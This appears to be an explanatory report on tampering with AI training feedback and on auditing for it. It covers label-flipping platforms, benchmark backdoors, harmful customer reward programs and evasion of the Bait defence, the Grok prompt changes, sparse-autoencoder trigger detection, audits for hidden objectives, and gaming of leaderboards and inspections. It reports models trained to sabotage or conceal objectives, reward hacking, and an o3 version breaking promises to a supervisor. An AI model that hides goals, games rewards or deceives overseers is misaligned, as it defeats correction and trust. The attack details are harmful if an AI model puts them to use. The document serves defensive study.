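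In the fake-score attack, a user types something that looks like a rating at the end of a request, and the optimiser treats it as real feedback. The user needs no access to the scoring program. Marking where each request begins and ends removed most of the effect without lowering the helpfulness scores. The remaining rise of 7 points still roughly doubles the starting rate, but the marking is easy enough that any office using such a system should do it.

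Zhao and colleagues report the worst of 50 rounds. This suits a safety test but overstates how bad the result would usually be for a developer who stopped at an arbitrary round. To guard against a replaced score, they suggest comparing several independent scores and investigating large gaps between them, but they did not test this.

### Compromised suppliers

The benefits office may hire a company to do the tuning and send it clean preference labels. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, built a platform that searches a customer's data for one topic and flips labels only there. Their customer wanted a model that produced less hate speech, and the platform's classifier found hate speech in about a quarter of 6,192 comparisons. Flipping all of those labels lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. Language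 models tuned against the corrupted reward models also behaved differently from those tuned against clean ones, in some cases when the platform had flipped only a quarter of the relevant labels.

The customer could easily miss a fall of three to seven points, because even the clean reward models were right only two thirds of the time. Measuring accuracy by topic would make the fall much easier to see. If the test data had the same share of hate speech and accuracy on everything else stayed the same, an overall fall of 6.7 points would mean a fall of about 27 points on hate speech.

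The study shows that the attack is feasible but not how strong it would be on a modern system, because all the models had fewer than a billion parameters and a clean reward model, rather than people, scored their output. Customers can protect themselves by holding back some comparisons on sensitive topics and using them to test the reward model that the platform returns. This is harder if the platform returns only the tuned language model.

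Suppliers of training data have a different advantage, because they can make their data attractive. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, created data that raises a model's benchmark score while planting a backdoor. In one test, the model had to classify the sentiment of tweets, and the training data labelled texts about AI as negative whatever their sentiment. Training on this data raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on an untouched benchmark from 56% to 74%, but the model also labelled 99.7% of new, non-negative texts about AI as negative.

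The researchers tried 30 combinations of task, model and attack, with 2% to 10% of the source data poisoned. The benchmark score rose in all 30, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs containing the trigger. In some combinations, the attacker controlled the benchmark's own test questions, and the developer trained on them or on paraphrases. Paraphrasing erased rare words and invisible characters used as triggers, but a trigger based on a topic or an answer format survived. Removing paraphrases that closely resembled the original questions did not stop the attack.

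For two of the three tasks, Wu, Hong and colleagues compared the trained model with one that had received no extra training. The gains show why a developer would be tempted to use the poisoned data, but they don't show that the poison itself improves performance, because clean data might have raised the score just as much. The researchers also ran each combination only once and did not study whether real developers would adopt the data.

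Two standard filters found almost none of the poisoned examples, because they flag text that a language model rates as improbable or answers that are hard for the trained model. The poisoned examples were mostly *more* probable and easier than clean ones. On two tasks, every poisoned example was easier for the model than every clean one, so defenders should inspect both ends of a ranking by difficulty.

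The backdoor was much weaker under preference tuning. The researchers trained two models with DPO on data in which 10% of pairs favoured a response that was negative about AI. On new prompts about AI, the share of negative responses rose from 1% to 30% in Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5-7B. Yet after training, both models assigned a higher probability to the planted response in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs. A reviewer who reads only generated answers could therefore miss a planted preference that would be obvious from the model's probabilities on suspicious pairs.

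### Reward functions supplied by customers

Some companies offer reinforcement learning as a service. The customer supplies the tasks and a program that scores the answers, and the provider trains the model to score well. This program can reward anything, including harmful help. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) used a program that rewarded harmful help to train GPT-OSS-20B on Tinker, a commercial service. The model's harmfulness score on one test rose from 5 to 53 out of 100. They report that such an attack can cost as little as $20.

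Their defence, also called Bait, tests the reward program during training. Normally the model writes a group of answers to each task and learns from how their rewards compare. The provider secretly replaces some of those answers with harmful ones from a model that it keeps for the purpose, then calculates

δ = mean reward of the planted answers − mean reward of the model's own answers

If δ is zero or more, the provider treats the reward program as harmful for that group and reverses the sign of every reward. The model never trains on the planted answers.

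Suppose a group has two planted answers, which earn 9 and 8, and three of the model's own, which earn 3, 2 and 1. The means are 8.5 and 2, so δ is 6.5 and the provider reverses the rewards. The model's own answers now count as −3, −2 and −1, and training favours the one that the customer scored lowest. With an honest reward program, the planted answers might both earn 0 and the model's own 1, 1 and 0. Then δ is about −0.67, and training continues as usual.

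In the main experiment, one task in five was harmful. Without the defence, the trained model had a harmfulness score of 28.6. With it, the score was 6.8, about the same as before training, and accuracy on the legitimate task was 95.7% compared with 91.9%. On two other legitimate tasks, the defence cut the harmfulness score from about 60 to 14.5 on one and 22.0 on the other, but the results were less consistent and varied widely between runs.

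Bait missed fewer than 10% of the groups that a harmful program had scored. The false alarm rate on legitimate tasks was as high as 75% early in training and fell later. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues explain that a model fails almost everything early in training, so all five rewards are often 0. δ is then zero, which raises an alarm, but reversing the rewards changes nothing because they are all the same. This explanation doesn't cover every false alarm. If the planted answers earn 1 and 0 and the model's own earn 1, 0 and 0, δ is about 0.17, and reversing the rewards trains the model away from its one correct answer.

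A customer who knows about Bait can try to hide the preference by giving the highest-scoring answers a reward of 0. This works in the first example, where setting the 9 and the 8 to 0 leaves δ at −2. But once the model starts writing its own harmful answers, the customer can't tell them from the planted ones. If the planted answers score 9 and 7 and the model's own score 8, 2 and 1, setting the top two to 0 leaves means of 3.5 and 1, so Bait still raises an alarm. The customer has also stopped rewarding the answer that the attack was meant to teach. This tactic raised the share of missed groups to about 30% at most, and the final model was no more harmful when the provider planted six answers in each group of 24. With only one planted answer, the harmfulness score was 13.7.

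Bait added 4% to training time and 47% to memory use. All the models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The defence finds only the kind of harm that the planted answers contain. To test a reward program that scores memos, the benefits office would plant a few that recommend a fraud interview over a trivial sum and check whether they score higher than ordinary ones. After repeated alarms, the office would be wiser to stop training than to reverse the rewards automatically, since it can ask the program's author to explain it.

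### The changes to Grok's prompt

The best-known cases of altered instructions in a deployed product involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said on X that an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation, and that the company had reversed it once users pointed it out.

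In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said on X the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had got around the company's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

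Restoring the old text was enough to undo both Grok changes, because they affected a deployed model's instructions and not its training. Restoring an old rubric would not be enough, because every label that judges produced under the altered version would stay in the dataset, and any model trained on those labels would keep what it learned. The Grok changes were also easy to notice because users saw the answers, whereas few people outside the office would ever see a judge's verdicts.

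### Checking an edit before it takes effect

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that developers should treat the design and validation of rubrics as part of security rather than routine administration. The benefits office therefore needs to record every version of its guidance and attach the version's fingerprint to each label. The record should cover everything that can change a verdict, including the judge model, its settings, the examples it is given and the code that turns its answer into a score. If a version turns out to be malicious, the office can find and re-score every label that version produced.

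Someone other than the author should approve each edit. People can bypass a review process, as the May incident at xAI showed, so the judging software should refuse to load any text whose fingerprint the approver has not signed. The approver also needs more than the text to go on, because people who compared the malicious rubrics with the originals tended to prefer the malicious ones.

The office should therefore keep a fixed set of test cases and re-score them after every edit, however small. The cases should come from the office's own work and include enough on each sensitive topic to report its results separately, because even two public benchmarks failed to expose the worst rubric. Whoever makes the edit should not see the cases, because Ding and colleagues' attacker succeeded partly by tuning the rubric against samples of the benchmark it had to pass.

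The office can also check an edit without knowing the correct answers, by running the judge on the same memos under the old and new text and comparing the verdicts. If an edit lowers accuracy on a topic by 9.5 points, at least 9.5% of verdicts on that topic must have changed. In a random sample of 50 pairs, the chance of seeing no changes would be below 1%. AI judges can also give different verdicts when the text stays the same, so the office should first run the old text twice to measure how often this happens.

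The direction of the changes is often more informative than their number. Suppose an author describes an edit as a clarification, but it changes 30 of 200 verdicts, 26 of them in favour of the firmer memo. The edit has done more than clarify, because random changes would be that lopsided only about once in 17,000 times. Some edits are meant to shift verdicts, so the author should state the intended effect beforehand and the approver should compare it with the result.

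Reviewers should also compare each new version with the oldest approved text. Ten edits that each change 2% of verdicts in the same direction could pass review individually but together change almost a fifth of all verdicts.

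## Testing a trained model for signs that its feedback was manipulated

Suppose an auditor at the benefits office learns that the engineer who kept the training logs could also edit them. The label records, assignment logs and version histories may then be false, but the auditor still has the trained models. If someone manipulated the feedback successfully, at least one model should behave differently as a result, and the auditor can look for that difference without relying on the records.

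### Accuracy on a reference set, by topic

The easiest test is to measure the reward model's accuracy on each topic in the reference set. Suppose that in 80% of pairs, the model picks the memo that trusted judges preferred. To detect a fall to 50% on one topic, with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the auditor needs about 13 pairs on that topic. Detecting a fall to 70% takes about 110. An auditor who checks 20 topics should use a stricter test to avoid false alarms. At a 0.25% significance level, detecting the fall to 70% takes about 230 pairs per topic, or 4,600 in all.

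This test can miss a backdoor. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examined four reward models, including one that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned. They had altered 10% of its training examples so that a trigger word in the prompt would reverse its preferences. On 2,312 ordinary pairs about harmlessness, the poisoned model matched the human label 73.9% of the time, while the three unpoisoned models matched it between 53% and 64% of the time. The poisoned model probably scored higher because its training data resembled these pairs more closely.

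Splitting the results by topic would not have helped an auditor find the backdoor. On a general benchmark covering six skills, the poisoned model scored 72% on safety, its best result, and 19% on mathematics. An auditor would have worried about the mathematics and trusted the safety judgments, which the backdoor reverses.

### Paired inputs

Adding the trigger word to the same harmlessness prompts reversed 92.5% of the poisoned model's correct choices. This is a paired-input test, in which the auditor changes one detail and keeps everything else the same. At the benefits office, the detail might be a landlord's name or a reference number on the claim form.

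If the name appears only in the memo, the auditor can compare the two versions' scores directly, because both memos answer the same claim. If it appears in the claim, the two versions are different prompts and their raw scores aren't comparable, so the auditor has to compare the lead of one memo over another:

shift = (lead of A over B with the detail) − (lead of A over B without it)

Suppose a reward model scores a cautious memo 1.2 higher than a confident one on an ordinary claim, which means a 77% chance that judges prefer the cautious memo. When the claim has a certain reference number, the cautious memo scores 0.9 lower than the confident one, a shift of −2.1, and the chance drops to 29%. After DPO, the auditor can use the implied reward instead of a reward model's score.

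A large shift does not prove tampering, because unpoisoned reward models are also easy to sway. In the same study, the researchers added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, without changing the content of either. This reversed between 33% and 76% of the unpoisoned models' correct choices, but only 27% of the poisoned model's.

The auditor therefore needs controls. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a control for models trained to favour a particular person or organisation. The researchers repeated their audit with four other names in place of the intended one, to check whether the model favoured only the intended one or any plausible candidate. The benefits office could compare the suspected landlord with 99 similar ones. If nothing is special about the suspected landlord, it has a 1 in 100 chance of having the largest shift.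 Even if it does have the largest shift, the cause may be innocent, because honest case records might show that this landlord's tenants have more overpayments.

### Comparison with a model trained without the suspect source

Suppose the landlord's name produces an unusual shift, and one supplier delivered most of the comparisons that mention it. The engineers can retrain the reward model without that supplier's data, using the same starting model and settings. If the shift disappears, the supplier's data probably caused it.

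One retraining is not enough, because results can vary a lot between training runs, as they did between random assignments in the chat-safety experiment. The auditor could train another 19 models, each without a random batch of data that matches the supplier's in size and mix of topics. If the supplier's data had no special effect, the chance that removing it would reduce the shift more than removing any of the 19 batches is 1 in 20. The comparison also accounts for the fact that removing any data on a topic weakens what the model knows about it.

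The test can miss a preference that two suppliers both planted, because removing either supplier's data may leave most of the preference in place. The auditor should therefore also remove the suspected suppliers' data together. If the records no longer show who supplied which rows, the best available comparison may be a reward model that the office saved before the supplier's first delivery. This comparison is weaker evidence, because other things will have changed since then.

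The comparison model should differ from the suspect one as little as possible. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and prepared two benign versions for comparison. All five came from a version with extra internal knowledge, and even the benign ones misbehaved more often than the public model. An auditor who had used the public model as the baseline could easily have suspected all five.

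### Inspecting internal features

A reward model turns each response into a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, each of which usually reflects several properties of the text. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites this list as a much longer one, in which most entries are zero for any given text. Each entry in the longer list, called a feature, is more likely to reflect a single recognisable property.

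*Preference Instability in Reward Models* used such features to detect the trigger. The researchers converted activations from the poisoned model's twelfth layer into 16,384 features and averaged each one over the response. They then calculated how much each feature differed between the two responses in a pair, and trained a small classifier on these differences to tell ordinary pairs from pairs in which the trigger had reversed the choice. The classifier was right on 92.7% of harmlessness pairs not used in training, compared with 54.3% for the same kind of classifier using the raw activations.

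The researchers also tried to repair the model's preferences without retraining it. One method finds the 200 features that rise most when the trigger is present and sets them almost to zero. Another trains a correction that adjusts the reward according to all the features. The table shows how often each method kept the model's correct choices on ordinary pairs, and how often it restored correct choices that the trigger had reversed.

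| Repair | Ordinary pairs still correct | Triggered pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress 200 selected features | 95.6% | 95.1% |
| Suppress 200 random features | 95.8% | 14.1% |
| Learned correction from all features | 97.7% | 21.3% |
| Adjust the raw activations | 98.1% | 0.8% |

Suppressing 200 randomly chosen features as a control restored few preferences, so the choice of features matters. The learned correction also worked well on questions about factual truth, restoring 91.5% of the reversed choices.

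These are strong results for a trigger that the defender already knows. The classifier learned from examples that contained the trigger, so it can recognise the same trigger in other inputs, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether an unfamiliar reward model has a backdoor. The study did not include a test on an unknown trigger word. It did include one on unfamiliar versions of another alteration, paraphrases that reverse an unpoisoned model's preference, and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model wrote the paraphrases.

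The method may still help an auditor who can't explain the strange scores on a batch of claims. It can mark the words that contribute most to the suspicious features, and in the study it consistently marked the trigger.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Auditing a model is harder when the auditors don't know what to look for. Researchers study this problem by training a model to hide something and asking others to find it. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model trained to conceal an objective related to reward hacking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it.

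Teams of people can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so later work used AI agents as the auditors. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents tended to fixate on their early guesses. The two most useful tools were those for inspecting the model's internals and for searching its training data, so an auditor who can't trust the training data loses one of them. The agents may do worse on an unfamiliar model, because the researchers developed them on the same test.

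Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent that could only chat with the tested model identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58%. An attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right, so in a real investigation each correct guess could come with nine wrong ones.

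Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51% when they planted the behaviour with documents describing it and used ordinary fine-tuning to train the model not to confess, but 22% when they planted it with example conversations and used KTO to discourage confession. A memo writer that learned from doctored examples is probably closer to the harder case. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although in one set of models they raised detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

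The audit by Treutlein and colleagues had the best result. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and then an experienced researcher had two hours to read the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence about each of the three saboteurs. Working alone, the agent exposed only one of them. It had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, but averaging scores over thousands of conversations hid the evidence. An auditor at the benefits office should therefore read the most suspicious memos instead of relying on an average score. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so this test was easier than finding a careful manipulation.

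### Telling manipulation from reward hacking

A model that earns high rewards for bad memos may have learned from dishonest labels, or it may have found a weakness in a reward model trained on honest labels. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for the second case. One language model, the Hacker, learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. A small network, the Auditor, reads the reward model's activations and learns to recognise when the Hacker is exploiting the reward model.

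The Auditor's good examples are responses that people preferred in the original data and that also did well on a separate measure of the task. Its bad examples are Hacker responses with a high value of

S = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's reward exceeds the preferred response's reward, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' rewards. C measures how closely two directions in the reward model's activations match: the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's response, and the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. It is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are at right angles. If the preferred memo scores 3, the rejected memo 1 and the Hacker's memo 6, G is 1.5. If C is 0.2, S is then 1.2 and the memo looks like an exploit, but if C is 0.95, S is only 0.075.

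Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The reward model gave the two groups almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor also estimated how likely each response was to be genuine, and its estimates averaged 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. Across tests of flattery, padding and cheating on coding tasks, it ranked a genuine response above an exploit 82% of the time. The paper also gives error rates of 4% to 9%, but these must come from a different set of responses, because errors that low would mean it ranked the genuine response higher at least 85% of the time. Reducing the reward for suspected exploits during training cut one model's cheating on coding tasks from 57% to 18%.

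This detector would probably miss manipulated labels, because it treats the recorded preferences as correct. If someone has flipped labels so that memos recommending fraud interviews become the "preferred" examples, new memos of the same kind will have a C close to 1, and the Auditor will learn to accept them. Checking the examples against a separate measure prevents this only if the measure covers the affected topic. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need other methods. An alarm from the Auditor therefore suggests reward hacking, but the absence of an alarm does not show that the labels are free of manipulation.

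Another approach is to test whether the model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing a task by any means and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The conflict between grader and leaders matters because a model told only what the grader rewards might assume that its developers want the same thing.

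The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke the promise at close to the higher rate before it read any of the documents, so it did not learn to lie from them, and believing that the grader rewarded honesty mostly stopped it from lying.

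The same method gave a larger effect in models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, switching the grader's preferred coding style changed how often the model used that style by 33 percentage points before the training that taught it to cheat and by 86 points afterwards. The method is less reliable when it finds no effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get consistent results, and a model they had trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. Testers must also be able to retrain the model.

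The result can't show whether anyone manipulated the grader, because a memo writer that follows its grader closely will adopt a preference planted in the grader as readily as one that arose by accident. The table lists what an auditor can infer from this and other observations.

| Observation | More likely cause | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The model favours one landlord but not similar ones | Manipulation | A real difference in that landlord's cases |
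| The effect disappears without one source's data | Something in that source's labels | An honest annotator with unusual views |
| The reward model already prefers bad memos among those written before tuning | Faulty labels or guidance | Honest raters who like long or flattering memos |
| Bad memos earn high rewards only late in tuning | Reward hacking | A planted preference that early memos never brought out |
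| Behaviour changes with beliefs about the grader | A habit of pursuing reward | The same habit, with a grader that someone has altered |
| Rewards rise while trusted judges' ratings fall | Either | Both causes produce this pattern |

The two causes can also occur together. A dishonest engineer could leave a loophole in the reward program and wait for the model to find it. The model's behaviour would look like ordinary reward hacking, and only evidence about the engineer could show that the loophole was deliberate.

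### Triggers that nobody tests

All these tests depend on the auditor's guesses about what to look for. The reference set has to include the affected topic, the paired inputs have to include the trigger, and Bait's planted answers have to include the right kind of harm. If a trigger can be any two words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are 400 million possibilities, and an auditor who tries 10,000 covers 0.0025% of them.

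Searching the training data for unusual phrases narrows the list of possible triggers but can miss some, since Fu and colleagues found in *POISONBENCH* that planted behaviour can extend to triggers absent from the poisoned data. This may occasionally help the auditor, because a phrase close to the trigger could also set off the behaviour.

Testing ordinary claims gives limited reassurance. If the auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen claims and the model handles all of them sensibly, then with 95% confidence it mishandles fewer than about 1 in 1,000 claims of that kind. But a claimant who knows the trigger can put it on the form every time, so the auditor should report which names, phrases and topics the tests covered, rather than state that the model has no backdoor.

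## Auditing an organisation that can shape what the auditor sees

The tests in the previous section assume that the auditor has the trained model and can run any input through it. A regulator inspecting the benefits office from outside usually has much less access. The office knows which figure the regulator will check and supplies the data behind it. It often knows the inspection date, and it may be able to tell an inspector's test case from a real claim. It can therefore improve its audit results without treating any claimant better.

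### Publishing the best of many tests

The simplest way to shape what an auditor sees is to run many tests and publish one. Chatbot Arena lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous names before they choose which to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for vision models.

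The size of the advantage depends on how much the variants' scores differ. If all the variants are equally good and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of s, the highest score is too high by an average of about 0.56s with two variants, 1.5s with 10 and 2s with 27. The study's simulation is hard to use because the text gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

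LMArena, the site's operator, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Fifty equally good variants would produce that gain if s were about 5 points, so LMArena seems to be counting only the gain from luck. It argues that any larger gain must come from a better model.

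The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap. They do, but a company can profit from differences that are pure chance. Always publishing the higher of two scores this uncertain would add about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, which is harder to attribute to luck. (Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

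The remaining disagreement is whether a version that Arena's voters like best is a better model. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's operator as complaining that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". People who downloaded Llama 4 got a different version. Willison also criticised the operator's first reply to the study for ignoring the incentive to test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

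The rules have changed since then. From May 2025, if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena (2025) marked the model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. By April 2026, Arena applied a similar label to every model tested anonymously before release, although it no longer gave a number of fresh votes (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). A company that offers a model on Arena before release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

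The study had recommended permanently publishing every private score and setting a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither. Fresh votes remove the advantage of luck, but a developer can still gain by choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters.

The benefits office could do the same by training ten memo-writing models and submitting the one that does best on the regulator's test. The regulator should therefore ask how many models the office tried, and test the chosen one on new cases.

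### Rewording the same harmful content

An organisation can also improve its measured results without improving its behaviour. Suppose a regulator limits how much harmful content a video platform recommends, and uses an automatic classifier to measure the amount. The platform can keep recommending the same videos but change their captions so that the classifier gives them lower harm scores. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes a harm measure that this tactic cannot affect.

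The auditor first publishes a list of changes that leave the meaning intact, such as a new caption or a paraphrase, and has people check which versions really are equivalent. Equivalent versions form a class. The auditor then gives every version the highest classifier score of any version in its class, so swapping captions no longer lowers the score. The average of these scores, weighted by how often the platform recommends each version, is M. The share of recommendations that are truly harmful, H, then satisfies

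H ≤ M/α + η

Here α is the lowest class score among the harmful classes, and η is an upper limit on the share of recommendations whose true harmfulness differs from their class's label. If the regulator allows an M of 0.20, α is 0.85, and all the labels are right, then at most 23.5% of recommendations can be harmful.

In one constructed example, each of three harmful items had an obvious version that scored 0.85 to 0.95 and a reworded version that scored 0.10 to 0.15. When the auditor scored each version separately, a platform seeking the most engagement could meet the 0.20 limit while recommending only harmful items. With class scores, harmful items fell to 7.4% of its recommendations. Across 500 randomly generated catalogues, harmful items averaged 100% of recommendations with separate scores and 11.6% with class scores. Burnat and Davidson invented all the classifier scores, so these results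 illustrate the mathematics but don't show how much real platforms could gain.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the class that the classifier handles worst. If the classifier gives every version of one harmful item a score of 0.05 or less, the formula allows a harmful share of 400%, which is no limit. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such classes separately as uncertified.

Labelling errors are just as serious, because the platform can concentrate its recommendations on the one version the auditor mislabelled. To set η, the auditor therefore needs a limit on the error for each version, and good average agreement between annotators is not enough. The guarantee also doesn't cover wordings outside the published list, tampering with the classifier, or lobbying over which changes count as equivalent.

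The benefits office could use the same tactic if a regulator counted recommendations for a "fraud interview" by searching for that phrase. The memos could instead recommend "a meeting to discuss discrepancies", with the same effect on the claimant. Counting both phrases would prevent this, but only after someone had noticed the second.

### Drifting between inspections

Suppose the office reports every month what share of its overpayment findings survive appeal. Inspectors recheck the latest figure when they visit, and always notice if it is false. They could visit every March, June, September and December, or roll a die in secret each month and visit if it lands on a five or a six. Both schedules average four visits a year. The table shows how many false reports go undetected, on average, before a visit exposes one.

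| What happens | Known quarterly dates | Secret monthly die roll |
|---|---|---|
| A fault starts by accident in a random month and continues | 1 | 2 |
| The office makes a lasting change just after a visit | 2 | 2 |
| The office reports falsely whenever it expects no visit | 8 a year, never found | 2 |

Random dates are worse at finding accidental faults, because the gap between visits is sometimes long, but they help against an office that can stop false reporting before a visit. Under the die roll, each false report has a one in three chance of exposure, which by the earlier formula deters lying if the penalty is at least twice the gain.

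The inspectors should roll the die every month instead of drawing four dates for the year, since after the fourth visit the office would know it was safe until January. They could also keep a fixed calendar and choose which month to check only after the office has filed its figures. This should work just as well against deliberate drift, provided the office can't rewrite the records behind the old figures.

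Burnat and Davidson's *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (2026) simulates this problem with 12 half-yearly reports and, in most schedules, four audits. A firm that knew the audit dates and overstated its result by 5 percentage points in every unaudited round was never caught, even when the auditor had drawn the dates at random. When the dates were secret, one firm overstated every report and another guessed the audit dates and was honest on those. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs, usually within the first few reports.

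A firm can also get past an audit by supplying less evidence. The auditor in the simulation raises an alarm only if the gap between the reported share p and the true share exceeds

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of cases behind the report. For a share of 50%, this allows a gap of 3.1 points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. A firm that cut its evidence from 1,000 cases to 100 could therefore hide a 5-point overstatement from every audit. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed this at the first audit, but the same rule would flag a small district that honestly had only 100 cases.

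Another simulated firm calculated each figure in five defensible ways and reported the best, which overstated the result by 4.5 points on average. This is the same as the leaderboard problem, and the remedy is to set the definition of each figure before anyone sees the results.

The simulated firms follow fixed rules and don't weigh penalties against gains, and the auditor learns the exact truth from every inspection. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers to make each weakness visible. Their results can help test an inspection plan, but they are not evidence of how often firms behave this way.

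### Hiding which cases the auditor is testing

Some organisations can see what an auditor is looking for. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Japanese regulators who searched Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements it found in Japan. The library then looked cleaner to the regulators than it would have to someone using other search terms.

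Very few changes may be enough to pass a test. Suppose a regulator checks whether a model approves two groups at similar rates, using 200 cases from each. If the difference is one percentage point above the permitted level, a provider who knows the cases can pass by changing two answers. A regulator who already knows k of the true answers, for example from asking as an ordinary customer, catches the provider with probability

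1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where m of the n answers are false and q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a case whose answer the regulator knows. With two false answers in 400, five known answers and a q of 0.8, that is only about 2%.

Godinot and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. The regulator and the provider agree on a set of cases much larger than the regulator will use.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and sends a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so that it cannot change any later.
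3. The regulator draws a random sample and fetches those answers by *private information retrieval*, in which the provider's computer processes an encrypted request without learning which answers it returns.
4. The regulator calculates the difference between the groups and compares the answers it already knows with the ones it received.

If the agreed set has 2,000 cases, split equally between the groups, the provider needs ten false answers instead of two to remove the same excess. That is the same proportion as two in 400, so the larger set does not by itself make the known answers more likely to expose a false one. The protection comes from the provider not knowing what a random sample will show. The sample may show a bigger difference than the full set does, so a provider who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to change more answers than the full set requires.

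The researchers calculated the effect for models trained on three real datasets, with the permitted difference set at half the true difference. Hiding the sample roughly doubled the chance of detection in most cases. In a test of racial differences in predictions of reoffending, the chance rose from 68% to 90% with 50 known answers, and from 11% to 21% with five. For a model of hate speech in different languages, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8% with 50 known answers, because the difference to hide was tiny and one group was small.

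These figures probably overstate the benefit. The calculation assumes that, in every test, the provider removes the whole difference between the groups when the sample is hidden, but only half of it when the sample is known. The theorem behind the calculation gives a number of false answers that is enough to pass, but a provider willing to take more risk could pass with fewer.

Even if the sample is hidden, a provider can also answer the entire agreed set with a fairer model than the one its customers use. Only the known answers can reveal this, so auditors must get them from a source the provider doesn't control. At the benefits office, inspectors could ask some claimants for their copies of decision letters and include those claims in the set.

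Retrieving an answer from a one-gigabyte table takes only about an eighth of a second. For a single audit, fixing all the answers before the regulator picks any should give most of the protection without private retrieval. Keeping the sample secret matters more if the regulator wants to use the same cases again.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them, so the benefits office's system would probably count. Article 15 requires such systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and two of its provisions concern the training signal.

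One provision applies to systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The benefits office's loop of visits to shared addresses is an example of this risk. The other provision requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning.

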